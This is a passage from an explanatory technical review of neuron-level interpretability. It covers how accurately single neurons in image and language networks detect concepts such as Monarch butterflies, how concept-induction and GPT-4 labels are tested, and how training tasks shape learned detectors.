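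Some kinds of training produce neurons that match concepts better than this. *Weight-sparse transformers*, language networks trained with most of their weights forced to zero, have neurons with unusually clear roles. In one such network, one neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks in computer code, and another responds only to single ones. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a search of this network that found neurons marking each of 16 categories of text. Their effects were often about ten times as large as those of autoencoder directions in the paper's main experiments. Those directions came from ordinary networks, so the comparison is stronger evidence about how training can change neurons than about neurons in general.

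## How accurately the named neurons detect their concepts

A neuron can match a concept far better than a random direction does and still detect it poorly. Judging a detector requires both precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs activating the neuron above its threshold that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron above its threshold. Zhou and colleagues required 75% precision to accept a neuron, but they measured precision only on the 60 image regions that activated the neuron most, and they didn't measure recall.

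### The Monarch butterfly neuron

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked beyond the 60 images that activate a neuron most strongly. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded how strongly each one activated 5,210 neurons in the last three layers before the output.

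The paper's main example is a neuron called fc6.1199. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the collection has 1,241 Monarch photographs, so those 59 are less than 5% of them. The others are spread over the neuron's whole range. Their average activation is 39, the highest is 95, and 72 of them don't activate the neuron at all.

Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies, but also more of everything else. Gale and colleagues measured the trade-off with informedness:

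informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of images without the concept that stay below the threshold. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a neuron that fires equally often with and without the concept. For each neuron, Gale and colleagues tried every class and every threshold and kept the highest informedness. Neuron fc6.1199 reached 0.82, and the best neuron they found, which also responds to Monarchs, reached 0.91. They report that more than 99% of the images above these best thresholds were not Monarch butterflies.

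That figure is slightly too high to fit the paper's other numbers. Because 72 Monarchs don't activate fc6.1199, its recall is at most 94.2%. With an informedness of 0.82, it can fire on at most 12.2% of the other images, so at most 98.7% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs.

Another popular measure of selectivity compares the average activation for a class, μ<sub>A</sub>, with the average for all other images, μ<sub>B</sub>:

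(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / (μ<sub>A</sub> + μ<sub>B</sub>)

In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined scored above 0.9, but a high score does not show that a neuron detects a class reliably. A neuron that responds to a single image from a class and to nothing else scores a perfect 1. Neuron fc6.582 scored 0.93 although only one of the 100 images that activated it most strongly belonged to the class. Another neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

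Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, and a different team had earlier found perfect detectors in small recurrent networks, which process words in sequence. Each of these neurons responded more strongly to every word with a given letter than to any word without it. They appeared only when the network had to remember several words at once. In AlexNet, even for the best neuron examined in the study, only 8% of the images in a class produced a stronger response than every image from other classes. Gale and colleagues suggest that keeping several things in memory requires neurons that don't mix them up, whereas AlexNet deals with one image at a time. They also admit that the difference may simply be due to size.

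### What people saw in synthetic images

Gale and colleagues also used activation maximisation to make 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 neurons. They showed each set to five or six volunteers and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

| Layer | Neurons for which at least 80% of volunteers saw an object | Of these, share where the object matched the class of the neuron's strongest photograph |
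|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| Next layer (fc6) | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The output layer is a useful comparison because training assigns each of its neurons a class of its own. Volunteers still didn't reach 80% for about four in ten of these neurons, so the test misses real detectors. By design, the right answer was also "no" when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect detector of stripes would have failed. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of more than ten to one between the output layer and the other layers.

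Agreement among the volunteers didn't guarantee a good label either. All of them saw an object in the images for one neuron, which they called "dogs". The photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but by the formula above, the neuron was most selective for the class "monitor".

### Rare concepts make detectors look bad

The figure of 99% sounds damning, but it says as much about the photographs as about the neuron. Only one photograph in 581 shows a Monarch. Imagine a neuron that fires on 90% of the Monarchs and on 8% of everything else, which gives it the same informedness as fc6.1199:

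| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterflies | 1,117 | 124 | 1,241 |
| Everything else | 57,624 | 662,671 | 720,295 |

Of the images on which this neuron fires, 98% are not Monarchs, largely because Monarchs are rare in the original photographs. If the neuron were shown equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, 92% of the images on which it fired would be Monarchs. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease with a good test. For half of the neuron's detections in the original photographs to be correct, it could fire on only about one in 645 of the other images.

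So recall and specificity describe the neuron, while precision also depends on how common the concept is. Gale and colleagues are right that fc6.1199 will mislead someone who uses it to tell whether a picture contains a Monarch. But in the example above, firing still makes a Monarch 11 times as likely as before, which could be very useful to a network that combines evidence from thousands of neurons.

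The rarity of butterflies doesn't explain the low recall. The 60 images that activate the neuron most strongly include less than 5% of the Monarchs, regardless of how many other photographs there are, and 72 Monarch images don't activate it at all. Readers can't see either fact from the top images alone.

A more serious limitation is that Gale and colleagues scored AlexNet's neurons only against the 1,000 classes it was trained to name. fc6.1199 might be an excellent detector of orange wings with black veins, but responding to other insects with such wings would count as an error, and so would failing to respond to a Monarch with its wings closed. Gale and colleagues grant that the neuron responds strongly to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Their scores show that it is a poor detector of Monarchs, but AlexNet could still have accurate detectors of unlabelled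 concepts, which are the subject of the lamp argument.

They came closer to that question with buses. They took 49 neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that had been labelled bus detectors because their IoU with buses was at least 0.04. Some of these networks had been trained to name scenes instead of objects. Among 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses, no neuron had more than 58 buses in its top 100. That is nearly 200 times what chance would give, but it falls short of Zhou and colleagues' 75%. One neuron with an IoU of 0.11 had no buses in its top 100 at all. (ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of another picture would have counted against the neuron.)

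### Two million possible labels

A longer list of labels makes it less likely that the right one is missing. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used a list of about 2 million classes taken from Wikipedia. Their method, concept induction, looks for a class that fits one group of examples and not another. It works like this:

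1. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. People had already listed the objects in each photograph, but the network never received these lists.
2. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, the photographs that reached at least 80% of its highest activation became positive examples, and those at 20% or below became negative ones.
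3. A program linked the listed objects to the Wikipedia classes and searched for the label that best separated the positive examples from the negative ones. A label could join two classes, as in "mountain and bushes".
4. They searched Google Images for the label and ran the results through the network.
5. They called the label confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of these new images.

This confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 neurons. In a test on further images, 19 of those 20 had significantly higher activations for images that matched their label than for images that didn't. The table gives some of the good and bad labels. "Coverage" is the share of the original examples that the label sorted correctly.

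| Proposed label | Coverage | Fires on new images of the label | Fires on images of other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The label "plank and casserole" sorted the original photographs almost perfectly, but its neuron fired on only three of 80 new images. The label "dishcloth and toaster" sorted the original photographs even more accurately, but its neuron turned out to respond more to pictures of other things.

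Coverage is a poor guide here because the numbers of positive and negative examples can differ greatly. Suppose a neuron has 5 positive examples and 1,000 negative ones. A label that fits no photograph gets every negative example right and scores 1,000 / 1,005 = 0.995. The label that combines plank and casserole may score well only because few rooms contain both.

The length of the list also makes it more likely that some label will fit by chance. If a label fits any given photograph half of the time, its chance of sorting 20 photographs correctly by luck is about one in a million. Among 2 million such labels, you would expect about two to sort them all correctly. The real list is shorter because many of the Wikipedia classes match nothing in the photographs, but allowing pairs makes it much longer again. A label from such a long list is therefore only a guess until someone tests it on new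 images.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, account for chance matches in another way. They compared neurons in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with hundreds of medical diagnoses from emergency department records. That gives about 3 million neuron-diagnosis pairs, of which about 150,000 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. So they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times, recorded the strongest match from each shuffle, and compared the real matches with those. Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed this test.

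### What "confirmed" means

Concept induction's test for a confirmed label mostly measures recall, and it is lenient because it must have counted any activation above zero as firing. Dalal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a neuron had to reach 80% of its maximum on a new image, but their results are inconsistent with that threshold. The crosswalk neuron's maximum was 10.9, so 91% of the crosswalk images in the final check would have had to reach 8.72, yet their average activation was only 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives some of the same percentages for any activation above zero.

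At that threshold, a neuron can pass while firing on nearly everything. The one labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, fires on 95.5% of images of central reservations and on 85.0% of the others. The 2024 study therefore added an error margin, which is the share of images without the concept that fire the neuron anyway. For this neuron, the margin drops quickly as the threshold rises:

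| Threshold, as a share of the maximum activation | Error margin |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% |
| 20% | 58.0% |
| 40% | 19.7% |
| 60% | 2.9% |

A higher threshold presumably loses many real central reservations too, as it does with the Monarchs.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler then misread their margins. The neuron for "buffet" has a margin of 12.4% at the 20% threshold, and they conclude that when it fires, it is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. That would follow only if buffets were fairly common. If 1% of photographs show a buffet and the neuron fires for all of them, it is still wrong about 92% of the time when it fires. This is the reverse of the mistake that makes the Monarch neuron look useless.

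The margins also came from Google searches, so the researchers checked them on 1,050 photographs like those the network had been trained on, with extra labels from crowd workers. Of 132 margins, 72 were significantly lower on these photographs, but the margin for buffets more than doubled, to 25.8%.

Combining neurons worked better than using one alone. Three neurons shared the label "skyscraper", and each fired on 52% to 70% of other images. All three fired together on only 29% of them, but still on 95% of skyscraper images. This fits the view that concepts are spread over several neurons, though "skyscraper" was one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognize.

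### Repeating the experiment

The same research group, at Kansas State University, repeated the experiment with different photographs. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained networks on five sets of scenes. They confirmed 15, 17 and 15 labels for the three sets with ten kinds of scene, 19 for a set with 30 kinds, and only 7 for a set with 50. They suggest that the number fell for the last set because there were few photographs of the added scenes and because scenes looked alike. One neuron, labelled "counter and bulletin board", passed the 80% test because it fired on 97.5% of the matching images. It also fired on 96.9% of the others, and the statistical test then removed it.

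*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) reports the highest success rate. The researchers confirmed the labels of 32 of 64 neurons, using a different scene collection and network, and 29 of the 32 also passed the statistical test. But 11 of the 32 labels more or less repeat the names of scenes the network was trained to recognise, such as "snowy mountain" and "skyscraper". Also, 18 of the 32 neurons fire on more than half of the images collected for other labels.

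Two of the 32 fire on fewer than 30% of the other images, and both are named after concepts that the network never received as labels. One fires on 96% of dishwasher images and 25% of other images, and the second fires on 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of other images. They are good examples for the view that single neurons learn unlabelled concepts, but they are only two out of 64 neurons.

There is no agreed threshold for confirming a label. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies concept induction to music and counts a neuron as firing only if it reaches 60% of its maximum activation, but only half of the matching recordings have to make it fire. Confirmation rates from studies with such different rules can't be compared directly.

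### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

A combination of concepts may describe a neuron that no single concept fits. Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), searched for formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They scored each formula by the IoU between the neuron's active region and the region where the formula is true.

A neuron that fires on lamps and candles, for example, overlaps better with "lamp or candle" than with either word alone. If it doesn't fire on street lamps, "(lamp or candle) and not street" is an even better match. Adding "or" lets the label cover more of what the neuron fires on, and adding "and not" excludes some of what it doesn't.

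The formulas describe neurons more accurately than single words do, but some of the gain is automatic. Allowing longer formulas doesn't rule out shorter ones, so the best score on the same images can't fall. A list of 1,197 concepts, like the one Bau and colleagues used, allows more than 50 billion three-concept formulas, though many mean the same thing. Nobody can check them all, so the search builds on the best short formulas. The reasons for testing "plank and casserole" on new images apply even more strongly here.

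A formula with "or" can also describe a neuron accurately without identifying a concept that the neuron detects. "Cat face or car front" may be exactly right for the polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, and it describes what activates the neuron better than "cat face" does. But when the neuron fires, we still can't tell which of the two is in the picture. So even when a formula scores high, we still need to check whether its parts belong together.

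### Labels written by language models

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with concept induction on the same 64 neurons. GPT-4 received the lists of objects in the positive and negative photographs and proposed a label for what distinguished the positive photographs, without choosing from a fixed list. A third method, CLIP-Dissect, used CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words.

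| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Of these, passed the statistical test | Different labels among the confirmed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The study calls concept induction the best of the three methods because it produced the most different labels, but GPT-4 had the most neurons with a confirmed label. Proposing broad labels probably helps a method get more neurons confirmed, since the test hardly penalises a neuron for firing on other things.

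Most research on labels written by language models is about neurons in other language models. The standard method comes from Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description, such as "references to the 1980s". A language model then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 meant that they rose and fell exactly in step.

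Most of the scores were very low. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this research, reports that only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 307, scored 0.8 or more.

A low score alone isn't enough to tell what went wrong. The neuron may be polysemantic, so that no short description would fit. GPT-4 may have described a simple neuron badly, and Bills and colleagues noted that language models often write descriptions that are too broad. Or the description may be good, but the model predicting activations from it may have used it badly. High scores are also uncertain because, as Feldhus and Kopf point out, a model that is good at spotting patterns may predict activations well from a mediocre description.

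In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions directly instead of using the predictions. They took each description to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that mention the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions that Bills and colleagues' method rated most highly had high error rates.

Many of the tests from 2024 and 2025 that Feldhus and Kopf list compare a neuron's activations on matching text with those on other text, much as concept induction does with images. Giving each neuron several descriptions and revising them, as Liu and colleagues did, has helped somewhat. The resulting descriptions are useful for deciding what to test next, but most are still far from accurate enough to predict when a neuron will fire.

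### Detecting, separating and approximating

Part of the disagreement over accuracy is about what a neuron must do to count as having learned a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define three levels. They wrote the definitions for the directions in a sparse autoencoder, but these also make sense for an ordinary neuron with a threshold:

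- **Detection:** it fires on every input that contains the concept.
- **Separation:** it also stays inactive on every other input in the data.
- **Approximation:** it makes few enough mistakes across all possible inputs, including ones unlike anything in the data.

"Detection" in this sense is much weaker than what most people mean by the word, because a neuron that always fires detects every concept. Concept induction uses a similar criterion but requires 80% recall instead of 100%. The neuron for "counter and bulletin board" nearly achieves detection but is far from achieving separation. The Monarch neuron achieves neither, though it does better on both than you would guess from its top 60 images.

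Geometry can also prevent a neuron from separating a concept. If you plot a neuron's inputs as points in space, the neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary, and changing its threshold only moves the boundary. The neuron can separate a concept only if one such boundary puts all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. If other things surround the concept, the network needs several neurons whose boundaries together enclose it, and the concept is present only when all of those neurons fire.

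Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For a concept surrounded by others, the best single direction scored 0.405, and seven directions together scored 0.887. On photographs of ten kinds of object, combining five directions raised the score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. A neuron that looks inaccurate and polysemantic may therefore mark one boundary of a concept that several neurons together detect accurately. But when the autoencoder allowed only the strongest few directions to be active at once, a single direction gave the best score for 12 of 15 concepts from photographs and reviews.

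F1, like precision, depends on how common a concept is. The imaginary neuron that fires on 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other images would have an F1 of 0.04 on Gale and colleagues' photographs. If Monarchs were one of ten equally common classes, its F1 would be 0.69.

Language models gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues looked in 36 Gemma-2-2B autoencoders for directions that stand for the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most specific direction that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these directions came close to matching their letter. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to respond to a "b" near the start of a token.

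They then tried to write a rule for what that direction does respond to. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, which would convince most people that the label was right, but it scored 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

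## Whether the training task decides which concepts appear

The dishwasher neuron that Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed is fairly accurate, even though the network's training labels didn't include dishwashers. But a dishwasher is a good sign of a kitchen, so training on scene names could still have rewarded the network for detecting one. To find out how much the task matters, researchers have compared the objects that neurons detect with those that no neuron detects, trained networks on other tasks, looked for concepts that don't help with a task, and tested networks with random weights.

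### Common objects and useful objects

Zhou and colleagues asked why their scene network had neurons for some objects and not for others. The network might learn the objects that appear most often in its training images, or the ones that help it tell scenes apart.

To compare these explanations, they needed photographs in which people had marked all the objects. They used 8,220 photographs from a collection called SUN, which has the same 205 kinds of scene as the training data but none of the same photographs. For each object, they worked out:

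1. how many neurons detected it, going by the names that crowd workers had given the neurons
2. how often it appeared in the photographs
3. for how many kinds of scene it was the most informative object, meaning the one that did most to identify the scene.

The number of neurons detecting an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was and at 0.84 with how informative it was. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that each measure accounts for on its own, about 29% for frequency and 71% for informativeness.

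Almost every bedroom has walls, but so does almost every kitchen, so walls do little to tell the two kinds of room apart. When Zhou and colleagues stripped down pictures of bedrooms, walls remained in only 28% of them, far less often than beds. If only exposure mattered, a network should have more neurons for the things that appear in every picture.

The two correlations still don't show whether frequency matters apart from usefulness. The two overlap, because an object can't be the best clue to many kinds of scene unless it appears in many photographs. If the correlation between them is 0.64, usefulness alone would explain the whole effect of frequency, since 0.84 × 0.64 = 0.54. If it is lower, frequency matters in its own right. Zhou and colleagues don't report this third correlation. They do report that a few objects are very common and most are rare, so those few could have a large effect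 on both results.

An object's size and consistent appearance could also make it both informative and easy to learn. A bed, for example, takes up much of the picture and looks similar in most bedrooms, which might help a network detect it whatever the task.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that *only* objects that are informative for the task get detectors. A correlation of 0.84 doesn't justify the "only", because it allows for exceptions. It also doesn't cover the 115 of the layer's 256 neurons that detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these neurons might represent textures or parts of objects, or that the network hadn't finished learning.

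### Training similar networks on other tasks

A more direct test is to change the task and see whether the concepts change. Bau and colleagues did this with AlexNet, using their IoU method to count the concepts matched by neurons in the last convolutional layer. Some of the tasks were self-supervised, meaning the right answers came from the data rather than from people. For example, a network can learn to restore the colour that a program has removed from a photograph.

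| What the network learned to do | What its neurons detected |
|---|---|
| Name the scene | The largest number of different concepts, including many objects |
| Name the main object | Fewer different concepts than with scenes |
| Match video frames with sounds | Some objects and parts of objects |
| Put the pieces of a picture in order | Some objects and parts of objects |
| Follow things through a video | Mostly textures |
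| Restore the colours of a grey picture | Mostly textures, and almost no colours |

Self-supervised networks generally had many neurons for textures and few for objects. Bau and colleagues proposed that neurons come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. For instance, people and cars make sounds, so detecting them should help a network match sounds with video, while textures might be enough for adding colour to a picture.

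The network trained to restore colour has almost no colour detectors because its input contains no colour for its neurons to respond to. The task explains this less well, since no other task in the table requires more knowledge of colour. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the training task decides which concepts appear.

The training images also changed in other comparisons. Photographs of scenes usually show many objects, while ImageNet photographs mostly focus on one. If a network trained on scenes has more object detectors, the reason may be the scene labels, the greater variety of objects in the pictures, or both. Several of the self-supervised networks learned from video, so their training images differed too.

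The shortage of object detectors in self-supervised networks may also be due more to the methods of the time than to the lack of labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that the activations of these networks were much less useful for classifying other photographs than those of networks trained with labels. The later infant network, trained on video without speech or labels, had neurons that could pick out helmets and staplers.

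Zhou, Bau and colleagues also trained an image network to help write captions, using photographs with five captions each, and many object detectors appeared in the network. But captions mention objects, so the captions served partly as object labels, as they did for CLIP.

A cleaner comparison uses the same photographs and labels for both networks. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained two networks with the same layout to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. One received ordinary training, and the other received adversarial training, in which the network must also give the right answer when the pixels have been changed slightly to fool it.

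| Concept | Neurons after ordinary training | Neurons after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2 | 30 |
| Dogs | 15 | 1 |
| Cars | 11 | 3 |
| Cats | 10 | 3 |

Khan and colleagues explain this by noting that small changes to pixels easily disturb the fine detail that distinguishes a dog from a cat, but have little effect on a large patch of colour. CIFAR-10 has no labels for colour, but the number of colour neurons rose 15-fold when the task made colour more useful. These counts depend on CLIP-Dissect, which produced the fewest confirmed labels of the three methods Dalal and colleagues compared. However, Khan and colleagues used it on both networks, so its mistakes probably don't explain such a large difference.

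Training choices other than the task can also affect which concepts appear. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. When Bau and colleagues trained their scene network without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, although the task and the photographs were the same. Its accuracy fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%. Starting from different random weights made little difference to how many concepts the neurons matched.

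To change which concepts networks learn, Khan and colleagues trained them to name scenes and added a reward for covering a wide range of concepts. In a small network, the number of neurons with a recognisable concept rose from about 106 to 148, and accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.3%. In a larger one, this number fell from 544 to 361, and accuracy hardly changed. Networks with quite different sets of detectors can therefore do the same task about equally well.

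The effect of widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which brought in more concepts only up to 768 neurons, points the same way. If the limit exists because recognising scenes requires no more concepts, a more demanding task should raise it. If AlexNet simply can't separate any more, it shouldn't. Bau and colleagues didn't run that test. But the extra concepts at 768 neurons did not make the network more accurate, and accuracy actually fell by about half a percentage point. It is hard to see how the task could have *required* those concepts. (The wider network also lacked some of AlexNet's later layers, so the extra concepts may have made up for their loss.)

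### Retraining a network for a new task

Engineers often take a network trained for one task and continue its training on another. Researchers can then follow the same neuron from the old task to the new one. Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object-classification network to classify scenes, and did the reverse with a second network.

About half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer kept their concept (139 of 256 in the first network and 135 in the second). One neuron switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two others switched from dogs to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the network that learned objects second, several neurons became dog detectors, as one would expect given how many dogs are in ImageNet.

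Most of the 117 neurons that changed in the first network moved to a concept similar to their old one: 47 in shape, 31 in texture, 18 in colour and 13 in type of object. The other eight showed no clear similarity. While it was changing, the waterfall neuron detected "white" and "crystalline". Training on a new task seems to adapt existing detectors, so what a neuron detects depends on earlier tasks as well as the present one.

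The half that stayed the same is harder to interpret. Those concepts may be useful for both tasks, or the neurons may have stayed the same because they did not hurt performance on the new task. Some labels may also have changed by chance, since neurons often switched between labels before settling on one. Continuing the training on the old task would have shown how many labels change without a switch of task.

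Khan and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to grade photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its neurons shifted from detecting objects towards detecting dots and other textures, which a doctor would look for in such photographs. The retina photographs contain no dogs or cars, so the new images could have caused this shift as easily as the new labels.

### Concepts that the task has no use for

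If the task decides which concepts appear, a network should do badly with concepts that have no label and no obvious use. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested this in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* with two ImageNet networks, using images of rangoli, a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns, and microscopy images. Neither subject is among ImageNet's classes.

They used 100 pictures of each subject and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. For each picture, they divided every activation by the total, so that each neuron had a share *P*. Averaging the pictures of a subject and doing the same gave its typical shares *Q*. They then measured how far a picture was from the typical pattern:

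KL divergence = sum over all neurons of *P* × ln(*P* / *Q*)

With two neurons and typical shares of 0.5 each, a picture with the same shares scores 0. A picture with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.37. A low average means that pictures of the same subject activate the neurons in similar proportions.

Rangoli and microscopy pictures had much higher divergences than pictures of cats, dogs and cars. The networks also labelled the unfamiliar subjects inconsistently. The most common label covered only 22% of the rangoli pictures in one network and 14% in the other. The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the pictures of unfamiliar subjects, compared with 89% to 99% for familiar ones. Part of this gap arises because Ponde and colleagues merged dog breeds, cat breeds and types of car when counting labels.

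The result fits the idea that the task decides which concepts a network learns, but it could also arise because rangoli patterns differ from each other more than cats do. Ruling this out would require training a network on rangoli and seeing whether the divergence falls to the level of the cats. The measure also averages over all 2,048 neurons in the layer, so a single excellent rangoli neuron would hardly affect it, and the test can't show that no such neuron exists.

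In a second test, sleeping and standing cats produced almost identical divergences. ImageNet has no labels for a cat's pose, and Ponde and colleagues suggest that training didn't encourage the networks to separate the two. Road photographs from India and Turkey did differ, although ImageNet has no labels for those countries either. The roads have different vehicles, plants and markings, which the networks may have learned to detect for other reasons. The photographs also came from separate collections, so differences between cameras might have contributed.

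Ponde and colleagues found a similar contrast in two language networks, which had learned to predict words. They divided the average distance between texts on different subjects by the average distance between texts on the same subject, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. Sentences about information security and about the theory of computation had ratios of 1.36 and 1.51 in the two networks. Tweets that people had labelled as hate speech and other tweets about the same election had a ratio of 1.01 in both. None of these categories had a label in training, but the two branches of computer science use different words, so the difference between them helps with predicting text. (A low ratio doesn't mean that the information is missing, since a classifier might still find a direction that separates the tweets.)

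### Training on broad labels

Another approach is to train a network on broad classes and look for the narrower classes within them. A network trained only on the label "aquatic animal" can classify every image correctly without distinguishing seals from fish. *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* (Li, Jia and Wang, 2016) used CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes with five narrow ones in each.

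The second-to-last layer of their network had 100 neurons in 20 groups of five, one group for each broad class. The output for a broad class was the highest activation in its group. The researchers trained the network using only the broad labels. They then named each neuron after the narrow class that most often made it the most active in its group, and used these names to classify pictures.

| Training | Accuracy on narrow classes, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on narrow classes, small ImageNet |
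|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| Broad labels only | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| Broad labels, with competition inside each group | 44.0% | 35.4% |
| AlexNet trained on the narrow labels | 50.3% | 47.2% |

With ordinary training, the neurons did no better than guessing. The task doesn't reward the neurons in a group for detecting different animals, because one neuron that fires on every aquatic animal is enough to give the right answer. On small ImageNet, the neurons scored well below guessing, which is odd and suggests that something besides missing concepts lowered the score.

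For the third row, the researchers added a rule that lets only about one neuron in each group be active at a time. The neurons specialised, and their accuracy came fairly close to that of a network trained on the narrow labels. So a network can form detectors for concepts that its labels don't distinguish, but here it needed the added rule. The design also fixed the number of narrow classes in advance, with five neurons for five classes.

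The ordinary network's failure concerns single neurons in the layer just before the output. Narrow concepts might still lie in combinations of neurons or in earlier layers, where a decoder could detect them. Hermann and Lampinen's decoder detected colours and textures that their task didn't require.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a more impressive result on weaker evidence. They trained a small three-layer network on about 300 broad ImageNet categories, with separate neurons for each category. They describe first-layer neurons that respond to specific things such as eggnog, second-layer neurons that respond to things that fasten or link, such as padlocks and chains, and third-layer neurons that respond to backgrounds such as water. According to two language models, the descriptions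 fitted about 83% and about 82% of the pictures that most strongly activated the neurons.

However, the network took activations from CLIP as input instead of photographs, and CLIP had already learned from millions of captions. Tang and colleagues also used CLIP to choose which neurons to test, based on how similar the pictures that most activated each neuron were, and they didn't check the neurons against ImageNet's narrow labels. The new training may have contributed very little to the eggnog neuron, because CLIP probably already separated eggnog from other drinks. A network with random weights on top of CLIP would have been a useful comparison.

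### What networks detect before training

To say that a network learned a concept, we need to know that its neurons didn't respond to it before training. Bau and colleagues applied their method to the scene network at many points during training and saw detectors for objects and their parts begin to emerge after about 10,000 steps. Each step used 256 photographs, so the network had processed about 2.56 million by then, or slightly more than one pass through the training data.

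Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed individual neurons during training. One already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446, and two others detected roads before switching to cars and airplanes. The researchers didn't single out the lamp neurons, but these seem unlikely to have detected lamps from the start if object detectors in general took so long to appear.

Khan and colleagues examined a different scene network after one pass through its 365,000 training photographs. Neurons in a late layer responded to lines, patterns and textures, and object detectors appeared later. Bau and colleagues saw no sign that neurons in their network's last convolutional layer went through a texture stage before detecting objects. The networks' different layouts may explain this discrepancy, but in both, object detectors appeared after training had begun.

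Simpler concepts can be present before training, as colour was in one of Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks. Khan and colleagues found that removing connections from a network can also reveal concepts. They trained a network, deleted 40% of its weights, reset the rest to their random starting values, and repeated this several times. The number of neurons with a recognisable concept grew, even though every remaining weight was back at its starting value. Most of the new concepts they describe were simple, such as colours.

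Training determined which weights were deleted, so the pattern of deletions contains information from training. The concepts were therefore not necessarily there before any learning. Khan and colleagues suggest that deleting harmful connections is itself a way of learning.

### How random weights can favour a concept

A neuron with random weights can, by chance, respond more to one class of picture than to another. Suppose its input is a small patch, and its weights happen to be 1 for the brightness at the top and −1 for the brightness at the bottom. The neuron then fires whenever the top is brighter. A patch with brightness 0.9 above 0.3 gives an activation of 0.6, while a patch with 0.3 above 0.9 gives −0.6, which the activation function sets to zero.

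Many lamps are bright at the top. If 60% of lamp pictures and 30% of other pictures activate the neuron, it fires twice as often on lamps, even though it has learned nothing. If half the pictures show lamps, using the neuron as a lamp detector would classify 65% of pictures correctly (60% of the lamps and 70% of the rest).

The network's layout adds to the effect. An image network applies the same weights at every position, so this neuron responds to a bright patch above a dark one wherever that pattern appears. The designers built in this ability to respond to a lamp in any corner of the room, though to an observer it would look as if the network had learned it.

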